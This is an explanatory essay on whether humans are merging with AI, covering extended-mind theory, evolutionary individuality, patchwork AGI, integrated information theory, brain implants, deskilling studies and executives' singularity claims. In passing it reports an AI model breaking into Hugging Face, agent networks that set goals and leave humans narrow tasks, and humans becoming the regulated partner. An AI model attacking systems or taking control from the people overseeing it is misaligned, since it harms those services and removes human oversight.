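Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for cases that fall between what a person intends and what a tool adds. Suppose someone starts a sentence, an AI system suggests the rest, and the writer accepts it. The writer approved the words but may not know whether they would have chosen them without the suggestion. People could lose track of their own contribution in this small way, although a record of the suggestions would show who wrote what.

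It is also doubtful whether an extended mind is a merger in the stricter sense. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound." Otto with his notebook is still Otto. The same review also proposes the reverse, in which people extend a machine's thinking. From 2007, for example, many websites asked visitors to type distorted words to prove they were human, and the answers helped computers read scanned books. Most visitors probably did not know they were helping.

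Otto is in a good position to judge whether he and his notebook count as one system. He knows that he has the notebook, how often he uses it and whether he trusts it. If he has merged with it, he has only failed to describe the situation that way. People who claim on this basis that humans have already merged with machines may be right, but they are describing facts that everyone could already see.

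Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, sets a higher bar. A navigation app can become indispensable without becoming part of anyone's mind, so Shi distinguishes five levels of integration:

| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | People could give up the tool without changing how they think | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI organises information, but people set the goals and judge the results | Common today |
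| Recurrent coupling | Person and AI regularly respond to each other over a long period | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make future behaviour depend on their joint history | Possible with AI agents |
| Constitutive integration | They jointly keep and revise memories that guide many kinds of thinking | Not established |

At the top level, a person's memories would change the AI's records, and what the AI retrieved would change what the person later remembered without its help. People might not notice, because an altered memory can feel just like an accurate one. But researchers who had kept the original records could detect the changes by comparing those records with what people remembered a year later.

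### One evolutionary individual

Biologists can instead ask whether a person and a machine leave descendants together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers when the two would become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. For that to happen, human-AI pairs would have to differ from one another, some would have to leave more descendant pairs than others, and descendants would have to resemble the pairs they came from.

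Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, are the standard example. They descend from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another microbe well over a billion years ago. They have since lost most of their genes, and dividing cells pass them on. Neither partner now reproduces without the other, so a change that harms one tends to harm both, even if it initially helps the other.

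Partners don't need a close bond before selection can act on them together. In an experiment that Rainey reports, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. The green ones grew faster. Every two days, the researchers kept the 30 wells with the most even mixture and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the selected wells still contained both colours, but when wells were chosen at random, the green bacteria took over every time.

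Rainey thinks a law could do for people what the experimenters did for the bacteria, by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto their children's devices. Parents already pass on phones, apps and subscriptions, so he thinks the transition could also begin without anyone intending it. He accepts that hammers and people have also influenced each other's development, but a hammer can't learn from its owner and change its response.

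Biologists often estimate the effect of selection with the breeder's equation,

R = h²·S,

where S is how far the parents of the next generation exceed the average on some trait, h² is the share of that advantage their children inherit, and R is the resulting change in the average. Suppose the trait is how well people work with their AI assistants, and those who become parents score 10 points above average. If their children receive copies of the parents' assistants and h² is 0.5, the next generation scores 5 points higher. If every child gets a new assistant from the factory, and genes and upbringing make no difference, h² is zero and nothing changes.

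The second case is closer to the present situation. A few companies supply most of the leading AI models and regularly replace them for everybody at once, so the model a child uses rarely descends from the one a parent used. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) says that current language models persist and improve without descendants. Such systems could change which people have children. But he thinks a human-AI combination largely falls short of full evolutionary individuality unless the combination itself reproduces.

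In an earlier opinion piece, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg imagined a global AI system that coordinates people but does not replicate (Bownds reproduces the opening in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). They thought AI might become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). By Rainey's later account, such a system could help bring about a new individual but would not be enough by itself, which makes the earlier proposal look less like a complete merger.

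The proposed early signs of a human-machine merger are weak evidence for one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) mentions AI's influence on whom people marry and hire, the feedback between users and AI systems, and growing dependence. A useful technology that never became part of an individual would probably produce all of these too. People can hardly live without electricity, but it has not made them into one organism. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes a similar point about societies, whose members may be unable to survive alone even though the society as a whole does not reproduce.

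Selection has also had very little time to act. The bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations of 28 years each would take 980 years. The first iPhone came out in 2007. Companies could evolve faster. Rainey (2026) suggests that a business might store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy the system into a new business and recruit people to work with it. If the new business resembled the old one and the most successful businesses left the most copies, selection could act on the combination of people and AI within years.

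Rainey warns that people may find such a transition hard to recognise, because AI first appears as a familiar tool that seems subordinate to them. But they could check most of what his test requires. They would know whether children received copies of their parents' AI systems, and statisticians could investigate whether particular combinations of people and AI left more descendants. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is clarifying how people could recognise a merger, not predicting one.

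People might have more trouble noticing a gradual loss of control. The host microbe gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which now regulates the mitochondria. Rainey sees no rule that the partner that starts such an association ends up in charge, so humans could become the regulated partner, as the mitochondria did. Each generation would inherit a little less independence and might regard that as normal.

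Some researchers believe that people have already overlooked a merger of this general kind. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Claes Andersson and Tamás Czárán that groups of early humans and their cultures formed higher-level organisms more than 500,000 years ago. If they are right, our species has always lived within such organisms, and nobody suspected it for at least half a million years. This introduction to the research also raises the question of how people could assess guesses about a level above their own. Andersson and Czárán's model is one attempt to do so. Their proposal remains speculative, and it concerns culture rather than machines.

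### A collective mind

A merger could also involve everyone at once. *Human societal development* traces this idea to Herbert Spencer, who described society as an organism in the nineteenth century. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher in Brussels, calls the modern version the global brain, meaning the network of all people and the computers and communication links that connect them. He holds that this network becomes more intelligent as its connections improve, much as a brain does when it learns.

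People already take part in this network, so under Heylighen's idea the merger could be under way without having a starting date. This also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the idea, since a better search engine could be a step in the growth of a global brain or only an improvement in search.

Kelly, the technology writer who criticised Kurzweil's charts, made a similar claim easier to test. In a 2008 essay, he suggested that the world's connected computers form a global superorganism, and he divided the claim into four levels, each adding a property: manufactured, autonomous, intelligent and conscious. This lets someone accept one level and demand more evidence for the next. Engineers could look for possible signs of autonomy, such as activity that protects the network without any person or company having arranged it, but they have no agreed way of looking for consciousness.

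Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed more specific signs of collective intelligence. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then writes the summary. If testers gave each agent the whole job, all four might fail, and the testers could wrongly conclude that AI systems could not do it.

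Tomašev and colleagues call this a patchwork AGI and warn that it "may lack a clear moment of arrival". Agents might gradually acquire complementary skills, or somebody might introduce a much better way of assigning tasks to them. They suggest watching for three developments:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems, across many fields, that no member can solve alone.
- New collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
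- Some agents form stable groups that exchange large amounts of information.

The first sign would not be enough if it didn't have to hold across many fields. A car factory builds things that no worker could build alone, but people don't usually conclude that it has a mind. Even with that requirement, a large university might qualify. The test therefore measures what a group can do but doesn't establish whether the group is one agent.

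A group can have views of its own in at least a limited sense. Suppose a committee of three will release an AI model only if it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but unsafe. If they vote on each question separately, safety and profitability both win by two to one, so the committee releases the model. Yet most of its members oppose the release, as all three can see from the minutes.

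Humans might also join a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues think the system would still count as one in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow tasks, such as work that requires a body. A courier who gets instructions from an app might not know whether they came from a manager or a group of agents. The company running the app could find out if it kept records and checked them. People could discover that humans no longer set the group's goals without settling whether the group had a mind.

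The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that a large group might even be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious*, starts from materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious. He argues that they should also accept that aliens who behaved like humans would be conscious, even if their bodies were built very differently, and that excluding aliens whose parts were spread out in space would be prejudice. The United States is also a physical system with widely separated parts that exchange a great deal of information and respond to their surroundings. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, adds that it even describes and criticises itself, for example through official reports.

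He leaves readers free to accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a relevant difference between the United States and the aliens, or become more sceptical of this style of argument. Looking for a difference seems the most natural option, but it requires a principle that excludes the country but not the aliens, and it is hard to find one that doesn't look made up for the purpose.

If Schwitzgebel's conclusion is correct, more than 300 million people have been part of a conscious being without noticing. They could not find out by asking it. If a government spokesman announced that the United States was conscious, a person would have written the statement, and could have written it even if it were false. Adding AI systems might make the country's descriptions of itself more fluent, but it would not solve this problem.

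### When the whole replaces its parts

In Schwitzgebel's argument, the citizens remain conscious whether or not the country is. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has a more alarming implication. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it is integrated, as measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much of the parts' influence on one another would be lost if the system were divided where this would do the least damage. Two unconnected computers have a combined Φ of zero, because separating them changes nothing.

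The theory also excludes overlapping minds. If one system is part of another, only the one with the higher Φ can be conscious. In a passage from his book *Galileo's Error*, quoted in The Conversation, the philosopher Philip Goff applies this to the internet. If online connections ever gave society more integrated information than a human brain has, society would become conscious and people would stop being conscious, their brains reduced to "mere cogs in the mega-conscious entity".

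Suppose every human brain has a Φ of 100, in arbitrary units. If society has a Φ of 99, there are about eight billion conscious people and no conscious society. If a few more connections raise society's Φ to 101, an increase of only 2 per cent, society becomes conscious and every person in it stops being conscious.

Schwitzgebel (2012) argued that Tononi's earlier work also implied that the United States was conscious, unless it was part of some more tightly integrated system. Tononi rejected group consciousness, and the ban on overlapping minds helps him do so. Schwitzgebel objects that the ban makes a person's consciousness depend on what happens outside them, even if their behaviour doesn't change. If people lost consciousness this way, their neurons could go on working as before, so they would still go to work and say that they were conscious, and nobody could report the loss.

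This is the strongest sense in which a merger could go unnoticed. If people would certainly say they were conscious in either case, their saying so is not evidence for one case over the other. Opinion polls, interviews and brain scans would not distinguish the two cases either, unless the new connections also changed what the brain did.

Someone who accepted the theory could in principle calculate Φ for a human brain and for the whole of society and compare the results, but in practice there are too many ways to divide either system to check them all. A system of n parts can be divided in two in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways. Ten parts allow 511 divisions. The 302 neurons of a small roundworm allow about 4 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers can use approximations, but they would need to trust them for both the brain and society.

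There are reasons to doubt that society is near the threshold. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, while two people in conversation exchange a few words a second. This comparison is only suggestive, because Φ does not simply measure how much information flows. Faster internet connections would not necessarily bring society closer to the threshold, because Tononi argues that conventional digital computers have very little integrated information, whatever software they run.

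The theory is also highly contested. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson restates his objection that the theory seems to imply that a large enough error-correcting circuit, even a simple one, would be far more conscious than a human. Tononi wrote a 14-page rebuttal. Some philosophers would keep much of the theory but allow conscious systems to overlap, in which case the members of a conscious society would remain conscious themselves.

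If Tononi is right, people who are conscious now can still conclude that society has not yet absorbed them, because they would otherwise have no experience. They can't use this to convince anyone else, because a person without consciousness would say the same thing.

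## What experiments and usage data show about a merger

Most tests of a merger depend on things researchers can measure, such as how fast information passes between a brain and a computer, or how well people manage after they lose access to an AI system. An exception is the test of whether a whole society is conscious, which nobody can measure.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface is the most literal way to join a person to a machine. Electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement record the activity of neurons, and a computer translates the signals into commands. Neuralink, the best-known maker, implanted its first device in a patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a running summary that still gave this figure in late October 2026. Other groups have implanted devices too, but even a world total fifty times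 higher would be only about a thousand people. Neuralink's participants are paralysed, and no health authority has approved its device for use outside trials.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. Picking one square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people convey 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one exceeded it in his first week.

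Writing is slower. In one trial, two people typed by trying to move their paralysed fingers as if on a keyboard. The faster typist reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Both used the system where they lived. The faster typist could still speak, but the other, who has the nerve disease ALS, could not, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute with a similar method.

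For comparison, English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next:

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brown trial, faster typist | 22 | about 2 |
| Neuralink typing, fastest reported | 40 | about 3 |
| Conversation (Neuralink's goal) | 140 | about 12 |
| Mouse, able-bodied person | | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink cursor, fastest reported | | over 10 |

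Bit rates from cursor tests assume that every square is equally likely to be the target, so they aren't quite comparable with bit rates for text. Still, the best implants seem to match a computer mouse at moving a cursor but carry language at less than a third of the speed of conversation.

A rival company, Paradromics, reports over 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This is the company's own benchmark of its hardware, so it doesn't show that a person can communicate that fast. But Paradromics rightly points out that words per minute can be misleading, because two devices with the same typing speed may have very different delays, and a long delay would ruin a conversation.

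Some of these users come close to the conditions for an extended mind. One participant uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and Neuralink says that after a few minutes people stop thinking about their hand and the cursor goes where they want. That is at least as close a connection as Otto had with his notebook. However, the signals travel only from the brain to the computer, and the device mostly restores what an injury or disease took away. Ashlee Vance's LIFE profile of Neuralink's first patient is titled *The Merge*, but its introduction describes the implant as a way to move a cursor. In July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant steering a wheelchair, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *420亿估值背后* (2026). This could change a person's life, but it doesn't make the user superhumanly intelligent, which is what Vinge expected of an intimate interface.

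The software in the typing trial may be closer to a merger than the electrodes are. A language model predicts what the user probably meant and corrects the text before it appears. This surely improves accuracy, but it might replace an unusual word the user wanted with a more common one. Phone keyboards do much the same thing without surgery.

Very few people have a brain implant, and nobody receives one without noticing. If much of humanity has already merged with machines without knowing it, the merger must have happened through ordinary screens and keyboards.

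### People and AI working together

If people and AI systems now formed effective combined minds, one might expect the combination to beat either of them alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had tested a human alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They put the results on a common scale with Hedges' g,

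g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a correction slightly below one for small samples. The combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of a little over 2 points.

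Results varied widely around the average. Working together helped when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which people saw the AI's answer and then gave their own. The last column below, added here, shows how often at least one of the two would be right if their mistakes were independent. A pair that always knew whose answer to trust could be right that often.

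| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Always trusting the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The bird-watchers got most of the possible benefit, while the people judging hotel reviews made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. A human made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems the researchers studied.

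Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the results for generative AI have so far been similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

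The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The researchers accept only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the newest models are probably missing. But better models might widen the gap, because when an AI system is much better than its user, the user has more ways to spoil a good answer than to improve a bad one.

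Some evidence suggests that the experiments underestimate what pairs could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers behind the 2024 review and found that pairs tended to do better when people learned afterwards whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results than either partner alone when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. In the 2026 analysis, pairs also did better when they divided the work, though this may reflect other differences between the studies.

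These results are most relevant to the first sign of collective intelligence that Tomašev and colleagues proposed for networks of AI agents, which is that a group routinely solves problems no member can solve alone. The average human-AI pair in these experiments doesn't show this sign. That isn't strong evidence against a merger, because a committee can be one agent even if it decides worse than its wisest member would, and most of these pairs had worked together only briefly.

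### The removal test

Taking a machine away shows more directly how much someone depends on it. Short-sighted people see badly without their glasses, but no worse than before they had them. Researchers therefore need to know how well people did before using the AI, while using it, and after losing it. Suppose a student scores 60 at first, 80 with AI, and 50 once the AI is gone. The AI was adding 30 points by the end, but the student's unaided score has fallen by only 10. If similar students who never used AI also fell from 60 to 50, the AI may not have caused even that drop.

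Ordinary usage data can't supply this comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that companies' records show what people do with AI, but not whether they are getting better at doing the work on their own.

The best-known study of what happens when doctors work without an AI tool they have been using is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months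 after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without AI.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop, though it would be alarming if it did. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised several doubts in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also asked whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could have lost a skill in three months or had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase in colonoscopies to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier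 ones in ways the study did not record, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex.

Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the decline in their skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that the doctors had changed but called the change "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed better trials.

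A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
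|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but the difference almost disappears after adjustment for differences in their patients, who were older in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish ratio was 0.69. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore seems unlikely in Norway, though the two studies used different AI systems and measured different outcomes. The Norwegian trial was also limited because it had no group that never used AI, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

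Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI had better results in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. So the evidence on colonoscopy is mixed, and the Polish result on its own probably deserves less weight than its fame suggests.

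Randomised experiments provide the missing comparison group. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Some could ask a chatbot based on GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, but lost access without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, the people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three fraction problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone.

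That gap was probably too large. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but AI users who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the answers. In a second experiment, they screened people with a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent for AI users against 77 per cent for the others. In a third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. In the second experiment, AI users who had mostly asked for answers did worst (65 per cent), while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. The AI users chose how to use it, so the difference between hints and answers may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each.

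These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and in two of the three experiments the AI group skipped significantly more of the last problems. The results may therefore show a brief loss of patience more than a loss of ability.

AI may also affect how well people learn new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. The sample was 52 engineers, most of them junior (InfoQ, 2026). According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, both groups finished in about the same time, but those with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Those who used AI to ask about concepts scored at least 65 per cent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. Because the library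 was new to the programmers, the lower scores reflect weaker learning rather than the loss of an existing skill.

Evidence about memory and lasting effects is more limited. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a later retention test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these experiments and concludes that they don't by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. It also cites a study that found no loss once the help was removed.

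People could easily miss such a loss if it happened. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles while they used AI overstated how well they did without it afterwards. Someone who judges their ability by the work they produce with AI may see steady improvement while their unaided skill declines. The decline would be too gradual to notice but easy to detect by testing them without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and record those results separately, which would let them compare unaided performance over time.

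Researchers can also apply the removal test by taking away the human, though they rarely describe it that way. In the merger that produced mitochondria, neither partner can now live without the other. In the bird task, taking away the AI lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, and taking away the human lowers it to 73, so the pair is more accurate than either partner alone. In the hotel task, taking away the AI lowers accuracy from 69 to 55 per cent, but taking away the human raises it to 73. The average result in both meta-analyses is closer to the hotel task, which means that people depend on the machine more than it depends on them, at least for the task itself.

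### Whether people are starting to sound like AI

A merger might also show up as people and AI systems becoming more alike. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", so researchers can use these words to trace the models' influence. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of those published in 2024. This shows that scientists use the tools, but not that they write differently when they work alone.

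Speech is better evidence, because people usually speak without help. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development transcribed hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common after its release in late 2022. Some speakers were presumably reading scripts that a chatbot had polished, but a later version of the study found a similar rise in podcasts, where people mostly talk freely. Podcast speakers may have picked up the words from ChatGPT or from other people who use it.

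An influence on opinions would matter more than the spread of a few favourite words, since people have always borrowed words from newspapers, television and one another. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The participants' views shifted towards that side, and most of them did not notice that the assistant was biased. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who got story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers liked better, but the stories were more similar to one another.

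People also influence language models, because companies train the models on text people have written. If people pick up habits from models and later models train on those people's writing, the two could keep converging without anyone intending it. This resembles the recurrent coupling in Shi's scheme, but across a whole population. It doesn't make any particular person and model into one system, just as two friends who come to talk alike remain two people.

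### Merger or heavy use

Dependence and influence are measurable, but people can depend on a technology without merging with it, as they do on electricity and writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memory. Few people today could do their jobs without written records, but hardly anyone concludes from this that they have merged with writing.

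Finding that people do worse without AI is weak evidence that they have merged with it if heavy use alone would make the same result almost as likely. Suppose the chance that people do worse without AI is 95 per cent if they have merged with it and 90 per cent if they only use it heavily. Observing that they do worse then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which would raise someone's belief in a merger from 10 per cent to 10.5. Many more studies of the same kind might establish the dependence beyond doubt and still barely change the probability of a merger.

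Evidence of shared memory would be more informative, because Shi's highest level of integration requires it, but the studies described here did not test for it. Users in the fraction experiments spent fifteen minutes with the chatbot. The colonoscopy software presumably marked polyps the same way for every doctor, so if the Polish doctors did change, the adaptation was one-sided.

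## Declarations that it has happened, and what experts say

In 2016, before any of these experiments took place, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that people had already begun to merge with machines. The New Yorker profiled him in its 10 October issue (SFist, 2016), and Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the key passage: "The merge has begun — and a merge is our best scenario." Otherwise, he said, either people would enslave AI or AI would enslave them.

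Several heads of technology companies have since made similar declarations. It helps to treat each one like a medical case report, which describes a single patient. A case report can alert doctors to a new disease, but they will first want to check that the symptoms match the diagnosis.

### Altman's merge and his gentle singularity

In *The Merge*, an essay that The Nation (2026) dates to 2017, Altman wrote that the merge had "already started, and we are a few years in". As evidence, he said that phones control what people do, social media feeds control how they feel, and search engines control what they think. He admitted that he was becoming addicted to the internet and could only "wistfully remember" having an attention span. He expected much stranger things later, including superhuman AI, but he also thought the merge could take the form of becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

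Altman described machines that influence people and people who improve the machines in return. This doesn't meet the stricter meaning of merger, which requires a single mind, agent or organism. Truthdig's essay, which reads the merge as a plan to replace humanity, also objects that befriending a chatbot doesn't sound like a true merge. Altman thought people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the merge would be gradual, and "gradual processes are hard to notice". Yet he had noticed this one by comparing his attention span with what he remembered. Plenty of other people noticed the change too and were complaining about their phones in 2017, though they didn't call it a merger.

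Altman (2025) applied the same idea to the singularity in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June. He began by declaring that "we are past the event horizon", but in the next sentence he described humanity as only "close to" building superintelligence. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that this differed from a system updating its own code without people. By Good's or Vinge's definition, he was describing the approach to a singularity.

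Altman suggested that people might fail to recognise a singularity because they get used to what AI can do. Someone amazed that it can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a novel, so "wonders become routine". This is plausible, but it means that a lack of public astonishment can't count against his claim. Altman also observed that an exponential curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Seth made the same point a year later to argue that such impressions are not evidence of a turning point. His argument counts equally against Altman's confidence that people had passed one by June 2025.

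Altman's essay also made a prediction that was easier to check, that 2026 would probably bring systems that produce novel insights. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in mathematics. The forecast was good, but someone who expected fast, ordinary progress could have made it too.

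Kahn (2025), writing in Fortune, thought Altman might be right about the event horizon and discussed the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that repeatedly rewrites its own code. Klainerman explains that the program tests its changes on programming benchmarks, and that some changes make it better at making later ones. This still falls far short of the self-sustaining process Klainerman has in mind. The program doesn't improve the language model it relies on, so its gains should run out unless somebody supplies a better model.

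### The declarations of 2026

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared on 23 March 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI system could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he answered that it already could, but he didn't require the company to last. He also put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. A system that produced one briefly popular app might pass this test, which is much easier than matching people at every cognitive task.

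In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) points out that people disagree on what AGI means and that recent research papers had concluded nobody had achieved it. On 6 September Huang announced AGI again, crediting OpenAI's new model, Astra. Fortune (2026) counted two earlier declarations by him. If Astra achieved AGI in September, it is unclear which system had achieved it in March. Shivam includes Huang among the leaders who have invoked the singularity, but the claim Shivam reports is about AGI, and The Week reports that Huang has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

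Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, made a more modest claim after Google's developer conference on 20 May. He said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Both images place the singularity in the future, so this was closer to a forecast than a declaration. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) counts his later move to a role focused on the future of AGI as part of the "clearest institutional evidence yet" that something extraordinary is approaching. The move may show how seriously Hassabis takes his forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right.

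Musk and Altman were less careful. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including the attack. Klainerman notes that Musk had already described humanity as "on the event horizon of the singularity" in February 2025.

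On 25 July, Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He recalled talking about superintelligence with his colleagues over lunch a decade earlier, without expecting to see it. But he did not say that superintelligence now existed. In 2025 he had suggested that AI would surpass human intelligence in all areas by 2030, according to the Bulgarian news report *„Чаках това през целия си живот“* (Vesti.bg).

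### What the critics require

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that the term has a precise meaning. They take two conditions from Vinge, that AI must improve itself repeatedly and that it must exceed human intelligence. This is a fair reading of Vinge's AI route to a singularity, but his account was looser because some of his other routes improved people instead of machines.

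Riemer and Peter argue that AI meets neither condition. A language model's internal settings, or weights, stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. This rules out a model that becomes more intelligent while it runs, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need one. In Good's argument, a machine designs a better successor, which it could do with fixed weights, much as engineers design better computers without redesigning their own brains.

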